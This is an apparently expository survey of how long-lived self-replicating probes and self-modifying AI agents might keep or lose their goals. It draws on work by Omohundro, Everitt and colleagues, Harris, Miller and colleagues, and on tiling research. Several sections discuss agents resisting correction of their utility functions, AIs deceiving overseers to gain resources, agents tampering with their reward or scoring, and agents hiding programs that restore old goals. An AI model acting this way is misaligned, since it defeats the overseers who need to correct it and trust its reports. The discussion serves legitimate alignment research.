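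The argument applies well to any network whose machines will copy whatever carries the right tag, as computer viruses show. It applies much less well to probes, because checking takes so little energy. Koonin and colleagues base the unavoidable energy use on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum of kT ln 2 for erasing one bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, the minimum for a petabyte is about 23 millionths of a joule. They note that real systems use many orders of magnitude more. But even at a billion times the minimum, checking would take 23 kilojoules, and accelerating a single kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 20 billion times as much. A probe that skipped the check would save so little energy that its descendants would need over 500 billion generations to grow from one in a trillion probes to half of them.

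The careless variant would also have to begin with an assembly error or an authorised change, because a probe whose check works will not build from a blueprint that omits the check. Cells have never had a designer who could give them such a check.

Parasites don't always take over in biological models either. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulates simple cells that contain separate genes. A quarter of the gene copies started as parasites that replicated 50% faster than the useful genes. Their share began to fall in the second generation, and they had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. Parasites outreplicated the useful genes within each cell, but cells with many parasites competed poorly with other cells. Koonin and colleagues accept that compartments can keep such systems stable, whereas in a well-mixed population the parasites can drive their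 hosts, and then themselves, to extinction. A probe that never builds from another probe's blueprint is already compartmentalized in this way.

### Mutant probes that eat their own kind

In 2005, Chyba and Hand suggested that some self-replicating probes might mutate into predators that consume other probes for their refined material. If predators kept the number of probes low, this might explain why nobody has seen any.

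Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea on a simulated network of 500 stars. At each star, the original probes multiply up to a local limit, and the predators live entirely by eating them. Both kinds also travel to neighbouring stars. In a test with a single star that could support 20,000 originals, the populations settled at 1,000 originals and about 430 predators. The originals also survived in substantial numbers across the network. With very little travel between stars, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle.

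*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* changes one assumption and gets the opposite result. A mutant that no longer recognises its relatives would probably still know how to mine asteroids, so it wouldn't starve when they ran out. With x originals and y mutants, the equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The originals multiply at rate α, lose members to predation at a rate set by β, and turn into mutants at rate B. The mutants gain from predation at a rate set by δ, die at rate γ, and multiply by ordinary mining at rate A. If A is greater than γ, the mutants grow exponentially even without prey. Eventually their predation outweighs the originals' growth, and the originals die out. This happens even when B is zero, if a single past mutation created some predators.

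In the paper's main example, the mutants win because they eat the originals. Without this predation, they would grow more slowly than the originals, at a net rate of 0.75 compared with 0.99. If A is zero, as in Forgan's model, both kinds survive. The newer assumption that predators can still mine seems more plausible, since a mutation would have to damage two separate abilities to produce a predator that couldn't.

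The equations also assume that any mutant can meet any original. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* gives a reason to doubt this during settlement. The originals spread outwards at top speed, while predators appear later, somewhere inside the settled region, and also have to stop to reproduce. They can't catch up with the frontier in every direction. Once the frontier reaches the edge of the galaxy, however, the originals have nowhere left to go. The originals might therefore finish exploring every star before the predators arrived, but predators would be a much greater danger to a goal of looking after those stars for a billion years.

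These calculations do not estimate how likely the first predator is to appear. The same paper compares the problem with cancer. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the replications needed to fill the galaxy, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. The paper concludes that the risk for the whole galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of the risk for one person, even without the benefits of good engineering.

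This is encouraging about settlement but not about the period after it. If 100 billion machines each needed replacing every 1,000 years, there would be 10¹⁷ replications in a billion years, ten times as many as in a human body. A predatory lineage would also have no host whose death would end it, as a tumour does. Engineers would have to build in the safety margin. If one replication in 10²⁰ produced a viable predator, the chance of any arising in a billion years would be about 0.1%.

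### Denying replicators the capacity to evolve

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose several protections for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Each machine would build two others per generation for 13 generations, giving about two million in total. Several nested layers of error-correcting codes would protect the blueprint. The machines' neural networks would have fixed weights to prevent learning, and the machines could receive messages but not send any to each other.

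The machines would need salt from Earth and certain metals from a central depot at the lunar south pole, so withholding either would serve as a kill switch by stopping replication. Ellery and Eiben also consider building all the machines in one central factory, but they reject this because it would remove most of the benefit of self-replication.

They also discuss a limit on the number of generations, modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends the same combination of coding and generation limits for interstellar probes, and says it can prevent the mutations that drive evolutionary divergence.

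Several of these measures would be hard to use on interstellar probes. A supply from home can't act as a kill switch for a probe meant to live off local material. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt wouldn't even work on Mars. A limit of 13 generations would stop the lineage 65 light years from home if each generation travelled five light years.

A generation counter can also give an advantage to probes in which it fails. A probe with a faulty counter has no advantage until the limit is reached, when every other probe stops reproducing and no longer competes with it for the remaining resources. Most cancer cells get around their own division limit in a similar way. The counter therefore needs at least as much protection as the goal.

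Ellery and Eiben think some evolutionary divergence is inevitable in a growing population despite these measures, and one interpretation they offer is that coding has "slowed evolution rather than halted it". For a stored goal, slowing may be enough, as the table of advantages shows. The ban on learning also causes trouble, because the neural circuits need small adjustments to make up for variations in manufacture. A probe that must deal with unfamiliar worlds for millions of years probably can't give up learning either.

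### Code that changes through learning

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and variants must spread at different rates. According to the paper, competition between developers is likely to meet all three conditions, and selection often favours selfish behaviour.

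Some people in online forums argue that any fully self-maintaining AI must evolve, even if it has no rivals. Its hardware wears out, so it has to keep building new parts. It also has to keep learning, so the code in those parts keeps changing. Some pieces of code will happen to have effects that get them copied more, and they will become more common whether or not they serve the AI's goal. This could be prevented, they argue, only if every one of an enormous number of variants had exactly zero advantage in being copied.

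That last step has the weakness Yudkowsky found in Metzger's claim, which is that an advantage can be above zero and still be too small to matter before the stars burn out. A single agent can also stop its parts from competing by rebuilding each one from a reference copy, however far a variant has spread. The stronger part of the argument is that learned code has no reference copy, so a controller has to judge whether each change is harmful and may judge wrongly.

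Remmelt makes this objection in an online exchange about Carl Shulman's proposal that probes could carry directives to start producing welfare once they had finished spreading. The directives might take up a billionth of a probe's storage, and error correction would preserve them. Remmelt replies that a probe adaptable enough to found new civilisations must write new code for itself, and can't check that code against the original. Shulman agrees in part. He says error-correcting codes keep the original programs available "for eons", and those programs can evaluate later changes. But the codes "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning".

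Forrest, whom Remmelt consulted, goes further and predicts that a small directive would lose its influence while the rest of the system optimised for speed. The file containing the directive should survive, since an error-correcting code protects unused bits as well as used ones. But a system that had learned for a million years without needing the directive might no longer respond to it properly. Forrest doesn't estimate how likely this is.

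Remmelt also worries that another group could launch probes that mutate freely and multiply faster. The careful lineage might then lose most of the galaxy even if it kept its goal perfectly. How much this matters depends on how large an advantage the mutating probes would have, and Remmelt asks in a note whether they would have any. Paul Christiano, whom Remmelt quotes, thinks that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time.

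### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris gives the most precise treatment of directed change so far. The model replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs, in which each program designs its successors and no program appears twice. Humans don't control the designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

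Fitness need not improve in this model, since a program may design worse successors, which design worse ones still. Harris then also assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which can only copy itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest level that any line of descent can reach or approach, and locked copies take over the population.

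Whether this favours goal preservation depends on which programs the locked copies come from. Locked copies of the original survive in large numbers only if no later design is fitter. If a later design has a 1% advantage, its locked copies will overtake the original's as quickly as any other mutant with a 1% advantage would, even though every copy of both designs is perfect. To keep the original goal by locking, a lineage would have to lock every copy from the start and give up redesign.

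Selection can also favour goals that nobody wanted. Suppose people give a program more computing power partly because it is useful and partly because it deceives them about its usefulness. Harris proves that if programs can approach maximum usefulness and maximum deception together, locking drives the population towards both. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the specific reward for deceiving people, though programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests. The model leaves out communication and strategic behaviour between AIs, and programs in it can't merge or reuse each other's code, so it doesn't show whether lineages would cooperate to resist selection.

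Inheritance in animals is a model for a less drastic arrangement than locking everything. What an animal learns during its life doesn't rewrite the DNA in its egg or sperm cells. Similarly, a probe could pass its knowledge to its offspring but give them the goal from a protected reference copy instead of from its own altered mind. Learning could then change how each generation understood the goal, but the next generation would start again from the original text. This works only if the parent is willing to pass that text on, since a parent with authority over the blueprint could write in a goal it had come to prefer.

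## Whether a rational agent would change its own goal

A parent probe that has come to prefer a new goal can write it into the blueprint so that every later check passes, because the probe can encode the goal with correct check bits, compute a new reference hash and sign the result with its own key. The repair program would then treat any surviving piece of the old goal as damage and protect the new goal as well as it had protected the old one.

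Designers could try to prevent the agent from changing its stored goal, but a capable agent might find a way around the restriction. An agent that did not want to change its goal would be safer, and according to a well-known argument, most rational agents would not want to.

### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, apart from a few exceptional ones. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a short version of the reasoning, which comes down to five steps:

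1. The agent takes whichever action it expects to do most for its goal.
2. Rewriting its own software is one of those actions, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards.
3. If the agent rewrites its goal, it will act on the new goal from then on.
4. An agent that acts on a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
5. The agent decides while it still has the present goal, so it judges the rewrite by that goal.

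The agent will therefore usually leave its goal alone and resist anyone who tries to change it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will probably keep the old goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

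Omohundro also expects such agents to work out exactly what their goals are and store them explicitly, because their future versions will rewrite themselves too and will need to know what to preserve. An agent whose goal was spread across neural weights would therefore try to write it out in a file, and a mistake in doing so could be very hard to notice later.

The first two steps assume an agent that reasons well and foresees what a rewrite would do. Omohundro thinks capable systems will tend to become rational because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, and a rival could charge it for every trip. To escape the circle, the agent must give up one of the three preferences, so becoming rational can change what an agent wants. Step 4 has exceptions even for a perfectly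 rational agent, and step 5 depends on the agent's design.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. At each step, the agent takes an action with two parts, a move in the outside world and a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step on. It can choose to keep its current one. The environment then returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and the agent multiplies the score of a step k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is below 1, so later steps count for less.

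In a parallel version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy (the rule by which it picks actions) instead of its next utility function. Both versions let the agent make any change at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, so a proof of safety also covers less capable agents.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. Its designer wants it to find good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

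Whether an agent would change its own goal depends on how it calculates the value of an action. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that it would choose differently after modifying itself.

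Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing well. After the rewrite, every move would score 1 under the new goal, so the agent might move at random and earn only 0.1 per step under the old one. A constant score of s per step is worth s/(1 − γ), or 10s here.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act on | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
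|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects a perfect score forever. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might type it by accident. The realistic agent expects one more good move and then random ones. This is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it does not type the command.

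Everitt and colleagues prove that in any environment, a hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to switch to the constant function, which always gives it a perfect score. They think that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. They worry more about the hedonistic agent because, after changing its goal, it might aim only to survive so that it keeps receiving the perfect score.

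### What the theorem proves

The main result, Theorem 16, is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. In the proof, an agent that has acted optimally so far considers a new policy that would act worse after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept at least a small probability, the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, so an optimal agent will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

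Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents do well by their original goal almost by definition, since the realistic value function measures success by that goal. They also prove that no optimal realistic agent will make a harmful change, however it breaks ties between equally good actions. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

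The theorem still allows the stored record to change. A realistic agent might adopt a faster program, or even a different utility function, if the resulting actions were just as good. The theorem also covers only situations the agent reaches through its own choices. A rewritten policy could behave terribly in a situation the agent would never have entered deliberately. This might matter for an agent that lasts a billion years, because a hardware fault could make it take a step it hadn't chosen.

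The model doesn't cover some ways of losing a goal. In the model, the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do, but a real agent may not. Learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy can specify in advance how the agent will respond to everything it learns. The chess agent might also leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

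A realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned about human values, the agent will prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

Theorem 16 also assumes that neither the percepts nor the utility scores depend on which modifications the agent has made. Everitt and colleagues call this a mainly technical assumption that is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But under this assumption, nobody in the model can read the agent's goal and respond to it.

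### When changing the goal pays

Omohundro's talk lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has to exist physically. In each case, the assumption that modifications make no difference to the scores or to the world is false.

One exception is a goal that refers to itself. Omohundro imagines an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. The agent best serves that goal by overwriting it. Omohundro considers this case obscure, and no sensible designer would choose such a goal, but a goal could refer to itself less obviously. For example, an agent with the goal of obeying whatever the founders' charter says would benefit from editing the charter, unless the goal specified the charter as first written.

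Another exception is a goal that takes up a lot of storage, because the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has proved the conjecture, it can delete the part that applies only if the conjecture is false. This would save very little memory if the goal is a short file, but could be worthwhile if the goal is an entire stored mind. An agent that expects to last a billion years should still be reluctant to delete anything, since it might later need a part it hasn't used for a million years and be unable to recover it.

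The most important exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, involves other agents. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then show the new function to a potential attacker. Revenge uses up resources, so an agent without this desire would not take it, and the attacker would know that. The new desire makes the threat of revenge credible, and if the threat deters the attacker, the agent never has to carry it out.

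Miller and colleagues extend this idea with three conditions that probably account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function. The conditions are that the AI expects the change to produce better results by its old utility function, that it cares how other agents will treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Promises work in the same way as threats. Suppose an AI offers Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has treated it well, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she doesn't believe the offer and treats the AI badly. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function to give breaking a promise very low utility, she can believe the offer and treat the AI well, which is also a better outcome by the AI's original utility function.

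A good reputation could also give others some reason to trust an agent, but the ability to rewrite goals weakens this effect. An agent that cheated someone could make itself honest afterwards and regain everyone's trust, so it has less to lose by cheating. Refusing to rewrite its goal then looks suspicious, as it would if a business partner declined a harmless spell that compelled honesty. An agent could therefore come under pressure to change its goal just because others know that it can.

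An agent might also change its goal to influence other agents. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips and expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green ones. Its enemies might then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal. This strategy can also backfire. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, each might rewrite itself to find any share under $80 unbearable. They would then fail to agree, and both would get nothing.

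Whether a rational agent would change its own goal depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful agent to keep its goal, because it has no need to please anyone. An AI with a few powerful peers would probably make some changes. If many AIs compete for scarce resources, have the same technology and can't coordinate, any that gives up slightly more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy gains an advantage. The survivors would end up devoting almost all of their utility functions to influencing each other. This resembles natural selection among copies, except that the agents make the changes themselves, without needing copying errors.

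The condition that others can observe the goal may be easier to meet for a long-lived agent than for a short-lived one. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI spread over light years must store its code in many places and would find it harder to hide its utility function. Many copies protect a goal from random damage but also give outsiders more places to read it.

### A merger worked through

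Suppose agent A wants only paperclips, agent B wants only thumbtacks, and they have found 100 tonnes of metal. Fighting over it would destroy 40 tonnes, and the winner would take the other 60. A has a one in four chance of winning, so it expects 15 tonnes' worth of paperclips, and B expects 45 tonnes' worth of thumbtacks.

A and B could sign a treaty that gives A 30 tonnes of metal and B 70. But B will be much stronger once it has used its share, and could then seize A's metal without a fight. B's goal gives it a strong reason to do so. A can foresee this, so it won't sign.

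If both agents instead rewrite themselves to want 30% of the metal made into paperclips and 70% into thumbtacks, B no longer wants to seize A's share, so A can accept.

| What happens | Paperclips (tonnes) | Thumbtacks (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 15 | 45 |
| B breaks the treaty, or only pretends to rewrite its goal | 0 | 100 |
| Both adopt the shared goal | 30 | 70 |

Each agent achieves more of its original goal by adopting part of its rival's goal than by fighting. B would achieve even more by faking the change, so A must be able to inspect B's goal before agreeing.

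The result holds for other figures too. If A wins with probability p and the war destroys a share c of the metal, A gains from any merger that gives paperclips more than p(1 − c) of the metal, and B gains if thumbtacks get more than (1 − p)(1 − c). These minimum shares add up to 1 − c, so whenever war destroys anything, some split is better for both than fighting. If A is certain to lose, any share is better for A than fighting. Omohundro similarly expects defeated military systems to accept changes that preserve some of their original goals, because the alternative is complete destruction.

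The exact formula for a shared goal affects what the merged agents do. In an example by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker each weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. If the goal adds the two numbers and paperclips need slightly less metal, the merged agents will make only paperclips. A safer formula would score each outcome by the smaller of (paperclips ÷ 30) and (thumbtacks ÷ 70), which is highest when the agents keep to the agreed 30:70 split.

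Miller and colleagues describe a worse danger, in which a third power arrives after the merger. It loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless the other two adopt its goal. Suppose they expect 20 tonnes of each product if they refuse, and 100 tonnes of thumbtacks and no paperclips if they agree. Their merged goal gives each product half weight, so refusing scores 20 and agreeing scores 50, and they agree. The original paperclip maker now hates paperclips, although it accepted both changes voluntarily and each made sense under the goal it had at the time. The formula that scores an outcome by the smaller of the two amounts would have prevented this, because agreeing would have scored zero.

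Miller and colleagues suggest that, at the first merger, the agent write a clause into its new goal forbidding any later change that would be worse by the original goal. If the agent adds such a clause each time, it will change again only if the change is an improvement by every goal it has ever had. This also protects the thumbtack maker, because the former paperclip maker can't go back to wanting only paperclips.

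An agent might also cheat by hiding a program that restores its old goal once its partners are less wary. After adopting the new goal, the agent would not want the old one restored, so Miller and colleagues expect it to search its own code for such a program, even if it doesn't remember writing one. The resources used in this search and the partners' own worry about a hidden program both make mergers less attractive.

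### Whether a merger loses the goal or serves it

One answer is that a merger ends goal integrity, because the agent used to act on a goal of making paperclips and now acts on a different one. If B became helpless a thousand years later, the original A would take all the metal, but the merged A would keep making thumbtacks. Repeated mergers could also dilute the original goal, leaving it with about a thousandth of the total weight after ten mergers at half weight each.

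The opposite answer is that A was only doing what its goal required. The goal was to have more paperclips, not to remain an agent that wanted nothing else, and merging doubled the expected number. If someone had asked A at the start what to do on meeting a stronger rival, it would have said to merge and then keep the bargain. The thumbtacks it makes later are part of a plan A chose to serve its original goal.

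Updateless decision theory makes this second answer precise. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that an updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In their example, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, because paying at that point would only lose it $10. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying earns an average of $45 per toss.

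Demski and colleagues suggest that an updateless agent should not need commitments. An updateless A could keep the thumbtack bargain while its stored goal still mentioned only paperclips, because keeping the bargain is part of the policy that produces the most paperclips. It would behave just like the merged agent. But its rivals would have to be able to check how it makes decisions, which is probably harder than reading a goal file. If they could read only the file, A would still gain by rewriting it.

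Under the definition of goal integrity, the first answer fits an agent that rewrites its goal, and the second fits an updateless agent that keeps it. The founders may care about a different distinction. Those who wanted as many paperclips as possible should be pleased with either agent, while those who wanted an agent that would never serve a rival have lost that with both. If the merged goal includes the clause that Miller and colleagues recommend, the original goal can only veto later changes, but that is enough to prevent the disaster with the third power.

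### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goal still has to be sure that its next version will keep it too. The realistic agents in the model by Everitt and colleagues know what each new policy will do. An agent outside the model usually can't predict every decision of a smarter successor, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the successor. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety, calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on it by Fallenstein and Soares.

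A cautious agent might accept a successor only if it could prove that the successor was safe. The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, similarly rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. If the successor also acts only on proofs, the original agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons as powerfully as the original agent, the original agent must in effect prove that its own reasoning is sound.

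Löb's theorem (1955) makes this impossible. Let P be any claim, and suppose an agent can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true". Let S be the sentence "if I can prove S, then P is true".

1. Suppose the agent can prove S. It can check proofs, so it can also prove that it can prove S.
2. Putting this together with S, it can prove P.
3. By its trust in its own proofs, P is then true.
4. So if the agent can prove S, P is true. This is exactly what S states, so the agent has just proved S.
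5. Since it can prove S, it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusted all of its own proofs could prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe, so its proofs would be worthless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, for self-modifying AI in 2013.

An agent can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms than its own. But that successor can approve only an even weaker one, so the line eventually ends. If the first agent had 100 extra axioms, each stating that the system below it was sound, it could have 100 generations of successors. At 1,000 years per generation, the line would last only 100,000 years.

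Researchers have tried several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that may think but not act, and so only helps its parent find proofs. This doesn't help a machine that needs a successor to replace its worn-out body. The paper also offers a solution that uses a nonstandard notion of which statements an agent may assert. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that a program can get a basic form of self-trust by proving that proofs of safety will exist in the future, without proving safety directly, but describes the method as brittle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in much the same way as the self-trusting agent, and presents two logics that don't.

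Demski has given up on the logical-proof approach and argues in *Seeking collaborators* that results about probability can be strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents who reason probabilistically. These agents can be confident in a successor without being certain of it.

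Demski and colleagues look for properties that tile, meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that only the agent's outward behaviour affects the results, and the agent could behave the same way without modifying itself. This assumption excludes cases where rivals reward an agent for what its goal file contains. The result also does not cover Vingean reflection, because no realistic agent could settle all its future decisions in one calculation.

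The proof needs much stronger assumptions for an updateless agent that makes one decision at a time. One is that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that the agent knows how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the quality of a chess move before finding it. They call their results sketches. Even these theorems show only that an agent wouldn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it.

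Progress has been slow partly because few people work on the problem. In late 2024, Demski knew of no other earlier tiling researcher who was still working on it.

If an agent accepts changes that will probably preserve its goal, without requiring proof, each change carries some risk. An agent that redesigned itself every 1,000 years would do so a million times in a billion years. Even if each redesign had only a one-in-a-million risk of losing the goal, the goal would have a 37% chance of surviving them all.

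## How imperfect agents lose a goal through changes they approve

The 37% figure assumes that every redesign carries the same risk. But the risk could grow, because each version of the agent judges the next one. A version that judges slightly worse than its predecessor might approve a successor that judges worse still. Everitt and colleagues' theorem rules this out only for an agent that always chooses the best available action.

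Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to study slightly imperfect agents. They found that one kind of small flaw can grow exponentially, while three others stay the same size.

### Four small flaws

Each step is again scored from 0 to 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a perfect score at every step forever gives a discounted total of 100. For the first three flaws below, a small number ε limits the size of the error.

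- An ε-optimiser has accurate knowledge but chooses imperfectly. Its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available.
- An ε-misaligned agent chooses perfectly by a slightly wrong utility function, which misjudges any step by at most ε.
- An ε-ignorant agent chooses perfectly from slightly wrong beliefs. The probabilities it gives to its next observation are off by at most ε.
- An impatient agent chooses perfectly but with too low a value of γ, so it cares too little about the future.

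With ε at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, the theorems allow these losses, out of a possible 100 from the step in question onwards:

| Flaw | Largest loss at the start | Largest loss after 1,150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.001 | 100 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 18 | 18 |

An agent with a wrong utility function still chooses perfectly according to that function, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it. It approves only successors that do as well by that function as it would have done itself, so the function doesn't change and stays as wrong as it was. The same reasoning applies to agents that have wrong beliefs or are impatient.

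An ε-optimiser has the right standard but sometimes accepts a little less than the best, and what counts as a little depends on when the loss comes. Suppose that from step t onwards the agent will do worse than it could by an amount δ. Seen from step 1, that loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The first version of the agent can accept any plan that costs it up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. It can't exceed the value of a perfect score forever, so the largest possible loss at step t is the smaller of

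ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

With ε at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, the limit doubles every 69 steps. It reaches 0.15 by step 500, 23 by step 1,000, and the ceiling of 100 after about 1,150 steps.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. The agent switches from each policy to the next, and with these numbers the first 1,146 policies act perfectly while all the later ones score zero. The plan counts as nearly optimal at the start because scoring zero forever from step 1,147 reduces its value at that point by slightly less than 0.001. If the agent had kept a single policy that was within ε of the best in every situation, it would never have fallen more than 0.001 short. The utility function never changes, so a program that compared the stored goal with a reference copy would find no difference.

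A loss that stays the same size can still be very large. Wrong beliefs can reduce the total by 18% from the first day, and impatience can reduce it much more. Suppose the founders wanted a γ of 0.999 but built an agent with 0.99, and the agent must choose between 69 perfect steps followed by nothing forever and 69 worthless steps followed by perfection forever. It narrowly prefers the first, which it values at 50.02 against 49.98 for the second. By the founders' standard, the first is worth 67 and the second 933. For a goal meant to last a billion years, a fixed loss of this kind seems at least as worrying as the flaw that compounds.

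### How much the worst case proves

A worst-case bound shows that these assumptions alone can't guarantee anything better. It doesn't estimate how a typical agent would fare, and Tětek and colleagues say that typical agents need not do this badly. They chose the worst case because a guarantee would be very desirable for a powerful system. Their model also strictly limits the size of each error, whereas a real agent would probably make many small errors and a few large ones.

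The bound can also understate the risk, because it limits only the average loss. Suppose an agent's first observation has a one in 100,000 chance of being a particular signal. A nearly optimal agent could adopt a policy that does well in every other case but scores zero forever after that signal. The expected loss is below 0.001, so the policy is acceptable, but an agent that sees the signal loses everything at the second step.

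Discounting causes the exponential growth. If the agent really cares 1% less about each successive step, it has made no serious mistake by its own standard, because it gave up only 0.001 of value as measured at the start. The problem arises when designers care about the distant future but use discounting for convenience, for instance because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think this is the likely case.

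Less discounting delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With γ at 0.999999, the loss could reach its ceiling after about 21 million steps, or 57,000 years at one step per day. An agent that gave equal weight to every step in a fixed period would avoid the problem, since a loss would count as much when judged from the start as when it happened. But it would have to stay within 0.001 of the best possible total over the whole period, which is an extremely demanding standard if the period is a billion years.

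The model also leaves out anyone who could correct the agent, and the agent does not explicitly know how error-prone it is. An agent that knew might be more reluctant to modify itself, but Tětek and colleagues leave this question open. They point out that the agent's reasoning about its own errors would be prone to the same errors.

### When learning moves the concepts

An agent can also lose its goal by learning something true. In the ontological crises that de Blanc describes, the agent approves a new model of the world because that model predicts better, and it may never consider that the change affects its goal.

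De Blanc's method of translating a goal gave a sensible answer for an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, but it works less well when the target is between the ends. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the right in a corridor it believed was four squares long. When it learns that the corridor has five squares, de Blanc's best translation assigns a utility of 1 to the second square from the right and about 0.5 to the middle square, which the agent had never wanted. The agent would still head for its original target if it could, but it would now rather be certain of reaching the middle square than have a 45% chance of reaching the target.

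If the agent translated each new goal from the previous translation, this kind of blurring could build up. Translating from the original utility function every time would be safer, but the agent would need to keep the original model as well as the original goal. De Blanc suggests going further and having the designers, before switching the agent on, translate the goal into every model it might adopt. This works only for models the designers can describe in advance, and the most disruptive discoveries are probably ones nobody has thought of.

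Designers could instead define the goal by the agent's own observations, which stay the same when the model changes. For example, the agent could maximise the numbers arriving through a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for what happens there. The agent might also learn to manipulate the channel.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a compromise for agents that learn their own model. The designers write specifications of the objects they care about, and the agent looks for matches in its learned model. This lets the goal refer to the world without fixing the model in advance. However, a specification can match the wrong thing, or too many things. For example, if an agent has to conserve a species and then learns that the animals it protects belong to two similar species, the specification may not determine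 whether it should save both.

Some people in online discussions doubt that a well-built agent would have such a crisis. They argue that if the designers write its beliefs and its goal in the same terms, it can never abandon those terms. It will either explain new observations within the old model or become increasingly confused, and its utility function will apply in both cases. This is a fair objection to the story in which an agent suddenly has a new ontology, but a very confused agent would probably pursue its goal badly. The argument also doesn't cover agents that learn their concepts from experience, as neural networks do, because they have no such fixed set of terms.

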